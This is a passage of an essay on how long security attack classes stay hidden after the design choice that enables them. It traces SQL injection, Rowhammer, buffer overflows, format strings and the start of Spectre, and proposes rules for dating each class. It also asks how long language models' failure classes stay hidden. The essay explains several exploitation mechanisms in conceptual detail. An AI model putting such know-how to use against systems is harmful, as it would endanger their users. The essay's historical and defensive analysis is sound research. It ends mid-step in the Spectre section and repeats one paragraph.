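# How long attack classes stay hidden after the design that makes them possible

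## What a discovery lag is, with SQL injection as the example

In computer security, a discovery lag is the time between when an attack becomes possible and when people discover it. Engineers make a design choice that unintentionally gives attackers an opening, and years can pass before anyone notices. The processor attack Spectre, which became public in January 2018, relied on a technique that chip makers had been using since the 1990s.

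A discovery lag is a property of an attack class, a family of attacks that share one mechanism and work on many systems. An instance is one flaw in one product. A programmer can often repair an instance by changing a single line, but the class remains because thousands of other programmers have built the same enabling feature into their own products. The enabling feature is the design choice the attack depends on.

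The discovery lag of an attack class is the time between the date the attack became possible against systems in use and the date the class counts as discovered. A design that exists only on paper does not start the lag. The end date is open to argument because "discovered" may mean the first published hint, the first working attack, or general recognition among designers and defenders. If a shop opened a website in 2005 and someone found a flaw of a well-known kind in it a year later, that year would be the lifetime of one instance. It would not affect the discovery lag of the class, which had ended long before.

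### Pasting form input into a query

SQL injection is an attack in which a visitor to a website types text that the site's database then runs as part of a command. SQL (Structured Query Language) is the standard language programs use to query databases. SQL injection is a good first example because its mechanism is simple and some manuals from its early years survive.

The design that makes SQL injection possible arrived with web forms, around 1993. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois explained in the guide to its Mosaic browser that the Web had offered essentially one-way communication before forms, and listed database queries among the new uses. To answer these queries, a site had to turn the visitor's input into SQL. The obvious method was to write the query in advance with a gap and paste the input into it, as NCSA's GSQL program did. Its developer,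 Jason Ng, explained in *GSQL PROC file commands* (1993) that a dollar sign marked the gap and that the program would substitute the user's input directly. Ng also wrote that GSQL did not check the contents of the SQL phrases. He meant this as a convenience, since it let developers use any functions their database supported.

Others quickly adopted the method. *HazDat*, an account of a project for sharing data on environmental hazards, reports that the project's staff found GSQL in February 1994 and had three forms querying their database within two weeks. Engineers at IBM regarded the pasting as an invention. In *Accessing relational databases from the World Wide Web*, Peng, Chen and colleagues presented "variable substitution" between web forms and SQL as their contribution. In *Accessing a relational database over the Internet using macro language files*, Nguyen and Srinivasan patented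 a gateway that built a complete SQL command from the user's inputs.

To see what can go wrong, imagine a company that puts its telephone directory online. A visitor types Murphy into the form, and the site sends its database this query:

```
SELECT phone FROM staff
WHERE name = 'Murphy'
```

The first line selects a telephone number from the staff table, and the second restricts the result to one name. The quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If another visitor types O'Brien, the second line becomes `WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`. SQL uses the same character for an apostrophe and a closing quotation mark, so the database reads the name as O and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. They are not valid SQL, so the visitor only gets an error message.

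Still, the database has treated part of what the visitor typed as instructions instead of data. A visitor who wrote that part as valid SQL could make the database run it with whatever rights the website had. The form and the database would both be working as designed. The problem is that the website pastes the visitor's text into the query, so the database can't distinguish the programmer's characters from the visitor's.

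### The Phrack article of December 1998

On 25 December 1998 the hacker magazine Phrack published *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, by rain.forest.puppy, the pen name of Jeff Forristal. Most of the article covers other weaknesses in web servers running Microsoft's Windows NT, and the part about databases comes last. Forristal had noticed that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one batch. A visitor to a website could therefore type a search value followed by a new command, and the server would run both the site's query and the new command. If the site's query continued after the visitor's input, the visitor could end with SQL's comment marker to make the server ignore the rest.

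One of Microsoft's two page formats already had a partial defence. It doubled every apostrophe a visitor typed, which tells SQL to treat the apostrophe as data and would have prevented the O'Brien error. Forristal pointed out that numbers in SQL carry no quotation marks, so a field for a telephone number could still be attacked. The other format, ASP, did not double apostrophes. The article's remedies are close to those programmers still use: doubling the apostrophes, checking that a number consists of digits, and, best of all, passing the visitor's text as a parameter to a procedure stored on the server instead of pasting it into raw SQL.

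A colleague of Forristal's had reported the problem to Microsoft before publication. According to Forristal, the company answered that it was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything to stop it. Forristal called the answer "hilarious". We have only his side of the exchange, and Microsoft's answer can be defended. Batches were an intended function of the product, and the unsafe pasting happened in pages that Microsoft's customers had written. An attack class can go unaddressed when every component behaves according to its specification, because no single supplier has a defect to repair.

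Motherboard's *The history of SQL injection, the hack that will never go away* (2015) calls this "possibly" the first documentation of SQL injection, and eWeek (2009) reported that it "is believed" to be the first public mention. The caution is justified, because a publication date gives only the latest date by which someone knew. An attacker who had worked it out in 1996 would have had good reason to keep it secret. Forristal had tested only one product, and asked readers whether Oracle and Informix databases had the same weakness. He later co-wrote a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq that described the problem in general terms: if a program fails to quote special characters in data correctly, an attacker may be able to interfere with the tables in the database.

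Others had come close earlier. *Safe CGI Programming* (1995), a guide for people who wrote the small programs behind web forms, summed up its philosophy as "Never trust input data." In November 1997 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems, warned that some of these programs let attackers run commands on the web server, and urged sites to clean up user input. SQL injection works the same way, but targets the database instead of the operating system. One reason nobody published the database version earlier may be that it did not yet seem important. Interviewed for *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?* (Kerner, 2013), Forristal recalled that few websites in the late 1990s ran a full SQL Server database.

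### From publication to mass attacks

Thefts followed within a few years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2003) said in its complaint against the clothing company Guess that a visitor used SQL injection in February 2002 to read customers' credit card numbers from the company's databases. The FTC also said that the risk of attacks on web applications was commonly known in the industry and that simple, publicly available measures could prevent them.

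In April 2008 attackers automated the method. Their injected command added a link to a malicious script to each text field in a site's database, so that the site then served the script to its visitors. Virus Bulletin's *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages* (2008) reported that sites of the United Nations and the UK government were among the victims. In *Mass SQL Injection*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Patrik (2008) estimated from a Google search that more than 510,000 pages had been modified.

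People often report that number as half a million websites, but it counts pages, and one site can have thousands of them. Dark Reading's *More Than 500,000 Websites Hit By New Form Of SQL Injection* does give a figure for sites, taken from the annual report of the Web Hacking Incidents Database, but it covers all of 2008 and is best treated as an order of magnitude. IBM's security researchers told eWeek that the SQL injection events they saw rose from 5,000 a day in May 2008 to 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009.

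Virus Bulletin blamed the attack on a vulnerability in Microsoft's ASP pages. ITPro's *Microsoft denies fault for massive SQL attack* reported that Microsoft denied this and blamed the way customers had written their sites. F-Secure's post supports Microsoft on this point. The affected sites ran Microsoft's web server and database, but the attack exploited badly written pages, not a flaw in either product. Each site had its own SQL injection vulnerability, so no update from Microsoft could have repaired them all.

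### Computing the lag

With December 1993, the date of the GSQL manual, as the start date, the intervals come out as follows.

| Event | Date | Time since December 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| "Never trust input data" (*Safe CGI Programming*) | September 1995 | 1 year 9 months |
| Forristal's article in Phrack | December 1998 | 5 years |
| Theft of card numbers from Guess (FTC) | February 2002 | 8 years 2 months |
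| FTC complaint describes the risk as commonly known | June 2003 | 9 years 6 months |
| Automated mass attack (F-Secure, Virus Bulletin) | April 2008 | 14 years 4 months |

Changing the start date has little effect on the lag. Requiring a documented site in use would move the start to the HazDat forms of early 1994 and shorten the lag to Forristal's article by two or three months. The end date matters much more, because on the strictest view the maxim of 1995 already contained the attack, which makes the lag less than two years. I don't find that view convincing, because of a textbook published in 1996.

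The length of the lag depends much more on the end date than on the start date. Requiring a documented site in use would move the start to the HazDat forms of early 1994, which shortens the lag to Forristal's article by only two or three months. On the strictest view, the maxim of 1995 already contained the attack, so the lag was under two years. The evidence against that view is that Matthew Healy wrote a textbook chapter a year later, with the maxim in print and security in mind, and did not arrive at the attack.

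Five years is a better measure of how long the class stayed hidden than the fourteen years to the mass attack, because the method and its remedy were both in print for more than nine of those fourteen years. During that time the delay was in repairing sites, and it continued long afterwards. Motherboard noted that one suspect in the 2015 breach of the British telecoms company TalkTalk, which exposed the details of at least 150,000 people, was born two years after the method was discovered.

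### Why a careful assurance can still be wrong

Healy's *Database Application Using CGI* has a section on security. Healy tells readers to keep strangers from seeing the database password in a program's source code, to beware of backup copies that a cracker could download, and to give each program only the access rights it needs. But Healy's sample search program pastes the visitor's keyword straight into an SQL query. Healy acknowledges this ("I do no error checking on input") and adds that real applications should validate what users enter, but the only example given is checking whether a submitted web address works.

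The toolmakers had similar concerns. Nguyen and Srinivasan let developers hide table and column names from users. NCSA warned developers in the GSQL installation guide to keep the file with the database logins and passwords out of reach.

All of this was good advice, but an auditor in 1996 could have checked a site against every item and correctly reported that it passed, while a visitor could still have rewritten the site's queries. Testing for an attack requires a description of it, and during the lag no such description is in circulation. A system that withstands every known attack may therefore still be vulnerable to classes that are in their lag, and running the known tests more thoroughly will not rule those out. General precautions can help a little. Healy's advice on access rights would have stopped an attacker from altering records by injecting text into a program that could only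 search, but not from reading whatever that program could read.

Language models in wide use may likewise have failure classes (families of unwanted behaviours that share a cause) that nobody has noticed yet. How long must an AI system be in use before people know its failure classes, and how many are likely to still be hidden at a given point?

An estimate from the security record takes these steps:

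1. Set rules for choosing the start date and the end date, and apply them to every case alike.
2. Build timelines for well-documented classes in processors, cryptography and internet protocols.
3. Pool the lags and correct them for right truncation, the bias that arises because a sample of discovered classes cannot contain the ones still hidden.
4. Compare the result with the lifetimes of individual bugs, with cases in which several people found the same class at almost the same time, and with the number of new variants that appear after a disclosure.
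5. Date the failure classes that people have found so far in deployed language models.
6. Judge whether a record made by chips, protocols and websites applies to AI.
7. Work out from the corrected lags how much is probably still unknown after a given time in use.

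## Choosing the start date: when the attack became possible

The plausible start dates for SQL injection all fall within a few months, but other attack classes depend on conditions that arrived decades apart. Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, has a lag of more than forty years if measured from one start date and less than five if measured from another.

There are four candidates for the start date, and each has something in its favour:

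- The invention of the enabling feature. Product announcements and patents usually date it closely, and it is the first moment at which a designer could have thought about the danger.
- The mass deployment of the feature. A prototype in a laboratory exposes nobody, and few outsiders can study a feature until they own a product that contains it.
- The moment the attack became physically or logically possible. Before then, even someone who knew the whole method would have failed.
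- The moment an attacker could reach something worth taking. Corrupting the memory of a computer that only you use gains you nothing. In a cloud data centre, though, the same chips may hold another customer's data, and a web browser runs scripts that strangers wrote.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A computer's main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor and has a transistor that works as a switch. The cells form rows, and a wire called the wordline runs along each row. To read from a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wordline, copies the whole row into a buffer and writes the charge back. Engineers call this activating the row. Capacitors leak charge, so the computer refreshes every row, normally every 64 milliseconds.

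In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that repeatedly activating one row of memory makes some cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster. If such a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips, even though no program has written to it. They closely measured how many activations it took to flip a bit on three memory modules. The most fragile needed 139,000 between refreshes, and a computer can perform more than a million in that time.

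The test program needed no special privileges. It read alternately from two rows that shared a buffer, and cleared the processor's cache each time so that every read went to the memory chip. When the program read from only one row, that row stayed open in the buffer and no bits flipped. The bit flips therefore come from switching the wordline on and off, not from reading itself.

Shrinking the cells made this worse. A smaller cell holds less charge, so a smaller loss is enough to flip it. Cells that sit closer together interfere with each other more, and finer manufacturing produces more cells that are unusually sensitive. The trend has continued, and Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, put the threshold for the newest chips at about 10,000 activations.

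### From reliability problem to working attack

Manufacturers had known for decades that memory cells could disturb each other. Kim and colleagues trace this knowledge back to the Intel 1103, the first DRAM chip on the market. Chip makers responded by isolating cells better and testing finished chips for disturbance. One production test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell only a thousand times, less than a hundredth of what it took to cause errors in the most fragile of the three modules.

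Intel's engineers knew about the modern form of the problem by 30 June 2012, when the company applied for a patent on a defence. Bains, Halbert and colleagues explained in *Row hammer refresh command* (2016) that some computers with DDR3 memory, the standard type at the time, were failing intermittently under heavy workloads. Researchers had traced the failures to repeated access to a single row. The proposed remedy was a command that refreshes the rows next to a heavily used one.

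The patent office did not publish the application until January 2014. FuturePlus Systems, a maker of memory test equipment, mistook that month for the filing date, which makes Intel appear to have learned of the problem eighteen months later than it did.

Kim and colleagues tested 129 modules made from 2008 to 2014 by three manufacturers, and flipped bits in 110 of them. The earliest vulnerable modules were made in 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. They thought their program could become an attack that takes over a computer with some engineering effort, but left that work to others.

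Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published such an attack the following March on the blog of Google's Project Zero security team. Their main target was the tables in which the operating system records which parts of memory a program may use. They caused a bit to flip in an entry in one of these tables, so that the entry pointed to one of the attacking program's own tables. The program could then rewrite its own permissions and reach all of the computer's memory.

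Seaborn and Dullien suspected that manufacturers had seen Rowhammer only as a reliability problem. According to the abstract of their 2015 Black Hat talk, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, most people still saw it that way after the 2014 paper, apparently because an attack that depended on chance seemed impractical.

### Four start dates for Rowhammer

DRAM came on the market in October 1970, when Intel released the 1103. The Computer History Museum's *1970* describes Intel's DRAM as the first significant semiconductor challenge to magnetic core memory. The idea of the DRAM cell is older than the product, so 1970 is too late for the invention date. For mass deployment, 1971 is a reasonable choice because the museum's *Intel 1103 1024-bit (1K) DRAM* gives that year for the chip and calls it the first widely used semiconductor main memory.

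The modules that Kim and colleagues tested show when the attack became physically possible. The earliest modules that failed were made around the end of June 2010 for one manufacturer, and in June and September 2011 for the other two. In each case, the first failures coincided with a new version of the chip, which probably means a new manufacturing process.

By 2010 there were also worthwhile targets. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, pointed out that data centres run different users' virtual machines on the same physical computer, so one user could corrupt another's memory. That arrangement was already common when the first vulnerable modules appeared, and browsers had been running untrusted scripts since the 1990s. Mutlu and Kim (2019), in *RowHammer*, describe later attacks by researchers in which one virtual machine took over another and a phone app that needed no permissions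 took over the phone. Since the targets existed before the vulnerable memory did, the last two candidates give the same date.

| Start date | Date for Rowhammer | Lag to Intel's patent application (June 2012) | Lag to the paper by Kim and colleagues (June 2014) | Lag to the attack by Seaborn and Dullien (March 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | October 1970 | 41 years 8 months | 43 years 8 months | 44 years 5 months |
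| Mass deployment | 1971 | about 41 years | about 43 years | about 44 years |
| Attack physically possible | mid-2010 | 2 years | 4 years | 4 years 8 months |
| Something worth taking within reach | mid-2010 | 2 years | 4 years | 4 years 8 months |

The discovery lag is two to five years if it is measured as the time people can use a vulnerable system before anyone notices. The decades before 2010 should not count towards it, because manufacturers already knew about disturbance and, as far as anyone has shown, kept it under control.

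The choice of start date strongly affects predictions. If a hidden class has the same chance of coming to light every year, an average lag of 44 years means that people would find only about one class in ten within five years of its start date. With an average of 4 years 8 months, they would find about two in three. A single case can't establish an average, but a few cases misdated by this much would dominate the average of a small sample.

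The long interval does show how much warning the designers had. They knew that cells could disturb each other and would keep shrinking, so someone could have predicted in 1990 that isolation between rows might one day fail. But that prediction would have been about future chips, and it would not have helped an attacker with the chips of 1990.

A more serious objection to the mid-2010 date is that, if the 1103 suffered from disturbance, a patient attacker could perhaps have flipped bits in 1971. The study can't rule this out, because its oldest module dates from December 2008 and it has no measurements for the 37 years before that. The measurements do show that the generation just before the vulnerable one was more resistant. Kim and colleagues could not flip a bit in any of the eleven modules older than the earliest vulnerable ones, even at the highest rate of activation. Bains and colleagues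 likewise associated the failures with the latest increase in density.

Eleven modules is a small sample, and a module that passes one test may fail another. Kim and colleagues hammered one row at a time. Seaborn and Dullien found that hammering the rows on both sides of a victim row flips far more bits, and that on many machines no other method works in a reasonable time. They reported flips after as few as 98,000 activations, according to the security blog cyber.wtf's overview, *Row hammer the short summary* (2016). Mid-2010 is therefore the latest defensible start date for DDR3 memory. The true date could be a year or two earlier, but the lag would still be well under ten years.

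### An old error that a later change made dangerous

In Rowhammer, each reduction in cell size brought a known weakness closer to being usable. Changes to software can do the same, much more abruptly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The researchers found it with an AI model built by their employer, Anthropic.

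The error is in FFmpeg's H.264 video decoder. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. In this table, 65,535 means that a position belongs to no slice. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but nothing stopped the decoder from counting up to 65,535 and giving that number to a real slice. If a video is built to make this happen, the decoder treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as real and writes data outside the memory set aside for it.

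Programmers introduced the confusion over the number in 2003, with the first version of the decoder. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. When it was discovered in 2026, the error was 23 years old and the vulnerability was 16. Carlini and colleagues rightly use the lower figure in their heading. A reviewer who passed the code in 2005 missed a programming error that attackers could not yet use against FFmpeg.

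The vulnerability lets an attacker crash the program by writing a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily do more with it. It belongs to a class that programmers have known about for decades, so the 16 years should not be included in a sample of discovery lags. People usually date a flaw from when someone wrote the faulty line, which here would have added seven years. The same problem arises when dating attack classes.

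### A rule for the start date

The start date should be the earliest date on which someone at the time, if given the finished method, could have used it on a system in ordinary use to get past a protection that people relied on. We can find it by dating each thing the attack needs and taking the latest date. Rowhammer needs DRAM as main memory (1971), rows weak enough to disturb (mid-2010) and a computer that runs programs its owner does not trust (well before 2010), so its start date is mid-2010.

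The rule refers to a protection instead of "something worth taking" because value is a matter of opinion. The owners of the HazDat database relied on visitors being unable to write their own queries in early 1994, whatever the data was worth. Under the rule, SQL injection therefore starts with those forms and has a lag of a little under five years. Forristal recalled that few sites had a full SQL Server database, so if the rule depended on value, one could argue that SQL injection did not matter until the late 1990s and had a lag of only a year or two. Low value helps to explain why nobody looked for the attack, but it is not a reason to count a shorter lag.

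A start date is probably too early if the finished attack fails on machines from that time, or if the same reasoning would justify an even earlier date. If Rowhammer is dated from the invention of DRAM, it is hard to say why it should not be dated from the invention of the capacitor. Another sign is that the attack goes undiscovered for a long time and is then found soon after a later change in the technology. All three manufacturers' modules began to fail within about fifteen months, and by the summer of 2012 both Intel's engineers and the university group behind the 2014 paper were working on the problem. This suggests that the new chips supplied the missing condition.

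A start date is too late if the same fault was already causing accidents before it. The 2014 paper is too late a start date for Rowhammer, since Bains and colleagues had described computers failing under heavy workloads, with no attacker involved, two years earlier. Better tests can also move a start date earlier if they break older machines that had passed previous tests. A lag close to zero is also worth rechecking, because it is easy to date a danger from when people began to talk about it.

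## Choosing the end date: first hint, first working attack or general recognition

People can take decades to discover an attack class. Someone publishes a remark that contains the idea, someone else shows that it works, and programmers start to guard against it everywhere only after that. These events were years apart for buffer overflows and format strings, two attack classes best known from C programs.

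The first hint is the earliest public text from which a competent reader of the time could have worked out the attack, so its date shows when the attack became knowable. The text has to identify something an outsider controls and the operation that mishandles it, but it need not mention security.

The first working attack is the earliest public demonstration of getting past a protection on a real system. A crash alone does not count. This is the best of the three dates for estimating how long a class stays hidden, because the demonstration is usually recorded in a dated document and needs little interpretation.

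General recognition is the point at which designers and defenders treat the class as a standing threat, looking for it or blocking it even in programs where nobody has reported a flaw. Repairing only the program that attackers used does not count. This date marks when defences against the class began.

### How a long line of input takes over a program

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as a line the user types. C does not check whether the data fits, so if the line is too long, the program keeps writing past the end of the buffer and overwrites whatever is stored there.

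When one function in a program calls another, the computer stores the address where the first should resume. This return address sits in a region of memory called the stack, close to the second function's own variables. Computer Archeology's *Morris Internet Worm* explains that a line of input that overflows a buffer on the stack can overwrite the return address. When the second function finishes, the computer jumps to the new address. Usually that address is meaningless and the program crashes. But an attacker can write the line so that the new address points back into the buffer, where the rest of the line contains instructions. The computer then runs those instructions with all the rights the program had.

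### Buffer overflows from 1972 to 1996

Adam Shostack argued in *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) that people understood buffer overflow attacks by 1972. His evidence is the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, which James P. Anderson wrote that year for the US Air Force. Anderson described an operating system that moved data between its own memory and a user's without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system with new code and "seize control of the machine". Anderson also considered how a programmer might escape FORTRAN's restrictions, for example by reading data from a file into an array and letting it run past the array's end.

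Anderson's description meets the test for a first hint because the user controls the data, the copying operation fails to check where the data goes, and Anderson says what the attacker gains. It was not yet a working attack. The study's appendix describes a break-in to a Honeywell computer, but the operators had removed file handling from its FORTRAN, which blocked the overflow method, so the attackers had to find another way in.

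Anderson was writing about systems in use, so the start date is 1972 at the latest. Unix then acquired the problem when Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie rewrote it in C. According to HackingPassion, that 1973 version has a buffer overflow in su, the program that checks a password before giving a user full control.

The Unix developers knew that long lines crashed programs. In a message quoted in *Has this been discussed on-list?* (McVoy, 2022), Douglas McIlroy recalled that his colleague Ritchie once fed a line of 2,000 characters to every program in the directory of basic commands. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised and nobody fixed them. The developers saw a crash as an ungraceful way of refusing absurd input. In *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (2014), McIlroy wrote that the idea of turning such ordinary bugs into security holes "was not a commonplace back then".

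The first working attack came on 2 November 1988. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford describes a program that broke into Unix systems, copying itself from machine to machine until it had reached thousands of them. One of its routes was fingerd, a service that answers requests for information about a computer's users. The service read each request with gets, a C function that cannot check length, and the worm sent a request long enough to overwrite the return address. Within four weeks programmers were discussing the mechanism in public. In *Insecure hardware*, Torek (1988) quotes a message pointing out that a long line let the sender put anything on the stack, which holds return addresses.

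McIlroy (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, dates general recognition to this worm. Defenders' behaviour suggests a later date. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods of Defense against Buffer Overflow Attacks* reports that they fixed the known flaws, and that attacks then stayed fairly rare until 1996 because few people knew the method and it was reputed to be difficult. In December 1995 someone published an overflow exploit for the Linux program splitvt. A month later, some people were still wondering how it worked, according to Threatpost's *Decades On, Buffer Overflows Still the Target*.

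Aleph One's *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* explained the method in Phrack in November 1996, and attackers began finding new flaws in large numbers. Shostack credits the article with getting defences built into compilers and operating systems. One of his readers replied that the surge in attacks might have prompted them instead. Either way, the defences came after the article, so general recognition came no earlier than November 1996.

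### Format strings from printf to wu-ftpd

C's printf function prints text according to a template called a format string. Codes that begin with a percent sign mark gaps in the template, and the program passes a value to fill each one. To print text a user typed, a careful programmer passes a template with one gap, followed by the text. Passing the user's text as the template is shorter, but it works only if the text contains no percent signs.

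Cowan, Barringer and colleagues explain in *FormatGuard* (2001) that printf cannot detect how many values the program has passed. It takes the next item from the stack for each code in the template. Most codes print that item, but %n treats it as an address and stores the number of characters printed so far there. As in SQL injection, the program treats untrusted data as instructions, so an attacker who supplies the template can use %n to change almost any word in the program's memory.

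Programmers were using printf in the 1970s, and Litchfield's *Windows 2000 Format String Vulnerabilities* traces the usual first exercise with it to Kernighan and Ritchie's 1978 C textbook. But %n became part of the C standard only in 1989, although some compilers may have had it earlier. The start date is when the last thing an attack needs became available, so for attacks that use %n to take control of a program, it is 1989. A template without %n could still make a program reveal parts of its memory, and that weaker attack goes back to the 1970s.

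The first hint came from an experiment reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) fed random characters to almost 90 Unix programs and made at least 24% of them crash or hang on every system they tested fully. One was the C shell, which reads and runs a user's commands. When a user asked to repeat an earlier command that the shell could not find, the shell put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to printf as the template. The shell crashed when the random input contained a code for a number, because it had supplied no number to print. Miller and colleagues then wrote an input by hand that made printf try to print a field 888,888,888 characters wide.

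Miller and colleagues published *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* as a technical report in 1989, though people often date the study to December 1990, when it appeared in a journal. The researchers explained the cause of the bug and recommended a simpler printing function. They filed the bug under "Interaction Effects" and did not connect it with security, though the same paper calls buffer overflows a potential security hole and cites the worm.

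Ten years later Tymm Twillman found the same mistake while auditing the source code of ProFTPD, a file server program. He posted a patch on 17 September 1999 to give people time to fix their servers. Three days later he published a working attack on Bugtraq in *Exploit for proftpd 1.2.0pre6* (Twillman, 1999). The attack used %n to alter the server's record of which user was logged in. Twillman wrote that an attacker with a local account could now easily take full control of the machine.

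Few readers saw more than another flaw in ProFTPD. In a brief notice on Linux.com, *Exploit released for proftpd-1.2.0pre6*, Cregan (1999) remarked that the program had been taking a bashing lately.

Attitudes changed in June 2000, when an exploit appeared for wu-ftpd, another widely used file server. According to *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition*, the exploit "abruptly" made the security world aware of the class. In July the programmer Alan DeKok told Bugtraq that the attack "appears to be new", ten months after Twillman had demonstrated it on the same list. DeKok offered a scanner that searched source code for the mistake. On 21 July Theo de Raadt, who leads the operating system OpenBSD, replied that he and two colleagues had already checked their source code for unsafe uses of printf and related functions (quoted in Glass 2000). This counts as general recognition, because two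 groups were by then looking for the class in programs where nobody had reported it.

| Attack class and start date | First hint | First working attack | General recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows, 1972 or earlier | 1972: lag unknown | November 1988: about 16 years or more | November 1996 at the earliest: about 24 years or more |
| Format strings that can take control, 1989 | 1989: less than a year | September 1999: about 10 years | July 2000: about 11 years |
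| Format strings that only reveal memory, 1978 | 1989: about 11 years | September 1999: about 21 years | July 2000: about 22 years |

Anderson's study is both the first hint of buffer overflows and the oldest evidence that the attack was possible, so the lag from design to first hint is unknown. Recording the lag as zero would imply that someone noticed the danger at once, but earlier systems may have been vulnerable for years.

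In both classes, the hint was published at least a decade before anyone publicly demonstrated the attack. Readers had to realize that a crash, which they regarded as a nuisance, might give an attacker control.

### Hindsight, secrets and names

The first hint of an attack class is a poor measure of when people should have known about it, because hindsight bias makes an outcome seem obvious once you know it. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018) credits Miller's study with discovering format string vulnerabilities. Miller and colleagues did find one, in a C shell error message, but nothing in their paper suggests that they recognised it as a way to attack a program. They sorted their crashes under eight known causes, including unchecked return codes, signed characters and race conditions. A reader in 1989 trying to predict the next attack class would have had no obvious reason to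 pick that error message.

Hindsight can also make an old defence look like evidence that an attack was already known. When Shostack asked for early descriptions of buffer overflows, a reader suggested the manual of the Burroughs B5500, whose hardware interrupted a program that used an invalid array index. Another reader checked the pages and found no warning that an attacker could use an overrun to take control. Engineers can build such a check just to catch programmers' mistakes.

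Some discoveries have no public date. Ritchie did not publish his experiment. Natalie (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, recalls that breaking into Unix was a sport at Johns Hopkins University and that overruns often caused crashes there, but gives no dates. Researchers also sometimes withhold warnings for fear of helping attackers, as one did with a weakness in the Domain Name System.

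Attackers have stronger reasons to stay silent. Rosenkraenzer (2000) quotes the opening comment of the wu-ftpd exploit, which marks the exploit as private and is dated 15 October 1999. If that date is genuine, someone had the exploit for eight months before its publication.

Dating an attack class by its name can give an end date that is too early or too late. Aleph One opened the 1996 tutorial with an existing slang definition of "smash the stack", which includes the remark "this is never done intentionally". Programmers had named the accident before most of them thought of it as an attack. Twillman called his discovery "argument attacks", so a search for "format string" could miss it. The abstract of the paper by Cowan and colleagues dates the discovery of this attack class to June 2000, but a later section credits Twillman with the first known discovery in September 1999.

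### A coding rule for two people

Even specialists can struggle with dates. In *ProFTPD mess from 1999*, people who maintained a vulnerability database tried ten years later to match ProFTPD's fixes to the published exploits. They could not tell whether one fix and a later exploit concerned the same flaw. Two people dating an attack class are more likely to agree if they use public texts and follow the same steps:

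1. Before searching for dates, agree on one sentence that states what the outsider controls, which operation mishandles it and what the outsider gains. Leave out product names and the name of the class.
2. For the first hint, find the earliest public text that states what the outsider controls and how the operation mishandles it. Copy out the passage. If a reader would have to guess either point, reject the text.
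3. For the first working attack, find the earliest public evidence that someone achieved the gain on a system in ordinary use. A real attack counts as well as a researcher's demonstration.
4. For general recognition, look for audits, tools or design changes meant to stop the attack in programs with no reported flaw. Use the date on which a second independent group published one, leaving out whoever published the first working attack.
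5. Use publication dates, and take 1 July if only the year is known. Record private knowledge separately. If the first hint is also the oldest evidence for the start date, mark that lag as unknown.

For format strings, the sentence could read, "A program passes an outsider's text to a printing function as the template, the function executes the formatting codes in it, and the outsider reads or changes the program's memory." Miller's paper passes step 2 because it explains how the user's text became the template. Twillman's post passes step 3, regardless of what he called the attack. The maxim "Never trust input data" fails step 2 because it doesn't name an operation. So for SQL injection, Forristal's article of December 1998 is both the first hint and the first working attack.

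The wording of the first sentence can still change the result. If the sentence for buffer overflows mentions the return address, Anderson's study, which describes overwriting code, no longer qualifies, and the first hint moves to 1988. The sentence should say only that the outsider's data overruns its place in memory and lets the outsider control what the program does next, because the part of memory overwritten varies within the class.

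## A timeline in full: speculative execution to Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are attacks on processors that researchers published together on 3 January 2018. Both let an attacker read data that should be inaccessible, such as another program's passwords, by exploiting work that the processor starts and then discards. They are a good test of the dating rules because engineers wrote about the design as they developed it, and one of the discoverers later published a chronology of the discovery.

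### What a processor does while it waits

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, long enough for the processor to carry out hundreds of simple instructions. Designers use several techniques to avoid wasting that time.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long. If the data a program wants is already in the cache, the read is quick. Otherwise the processor fetches it from main memory and leaves a copy in the cache. A program can tell which happened by timing the read.

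Out-of-order execution lets a processor start later instructions while it waits for a slow one, as long as their inputs are ready. The processor stores the results, then makes them official in the program's original order, a step engineers call retirement.

Processors speculate at branches, the points where the next instruction depends on a condition. If the condition involves a value that hasn't arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from how earlier branches went. It saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction is wrong, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path.

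When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results of the instructions it ran early, so the program gets the same results as if the processor had waited. But the processor does not restore the cache. If the discarded instructions read something from memory, a copy stays in the cache, and a timed read can reveal it. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that people had assumed wrong predictions had no security implications because the processor undoes their results.

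### How Spectre makes a correct program leak

Imagine a program that holds a secret and also answers requests from outsiders. Each request contains a number, x, and the program looks up entry x in a list. Kocher and colleagues use a fragment much like this one:

```
if (x < length_of_list)
    y = table[list[x] * 256]
```

The first line checks that x lies within the list. The second reads the entry and uses it to choose a place in a larger table. Multiplying by 256 spaces the places out, so that each possible value of the entry leads to a different cache line. The attack goes as follows:

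1. The attacker sends several valid values of x. The check passes each time, so the processor comes to predict that it will pass.
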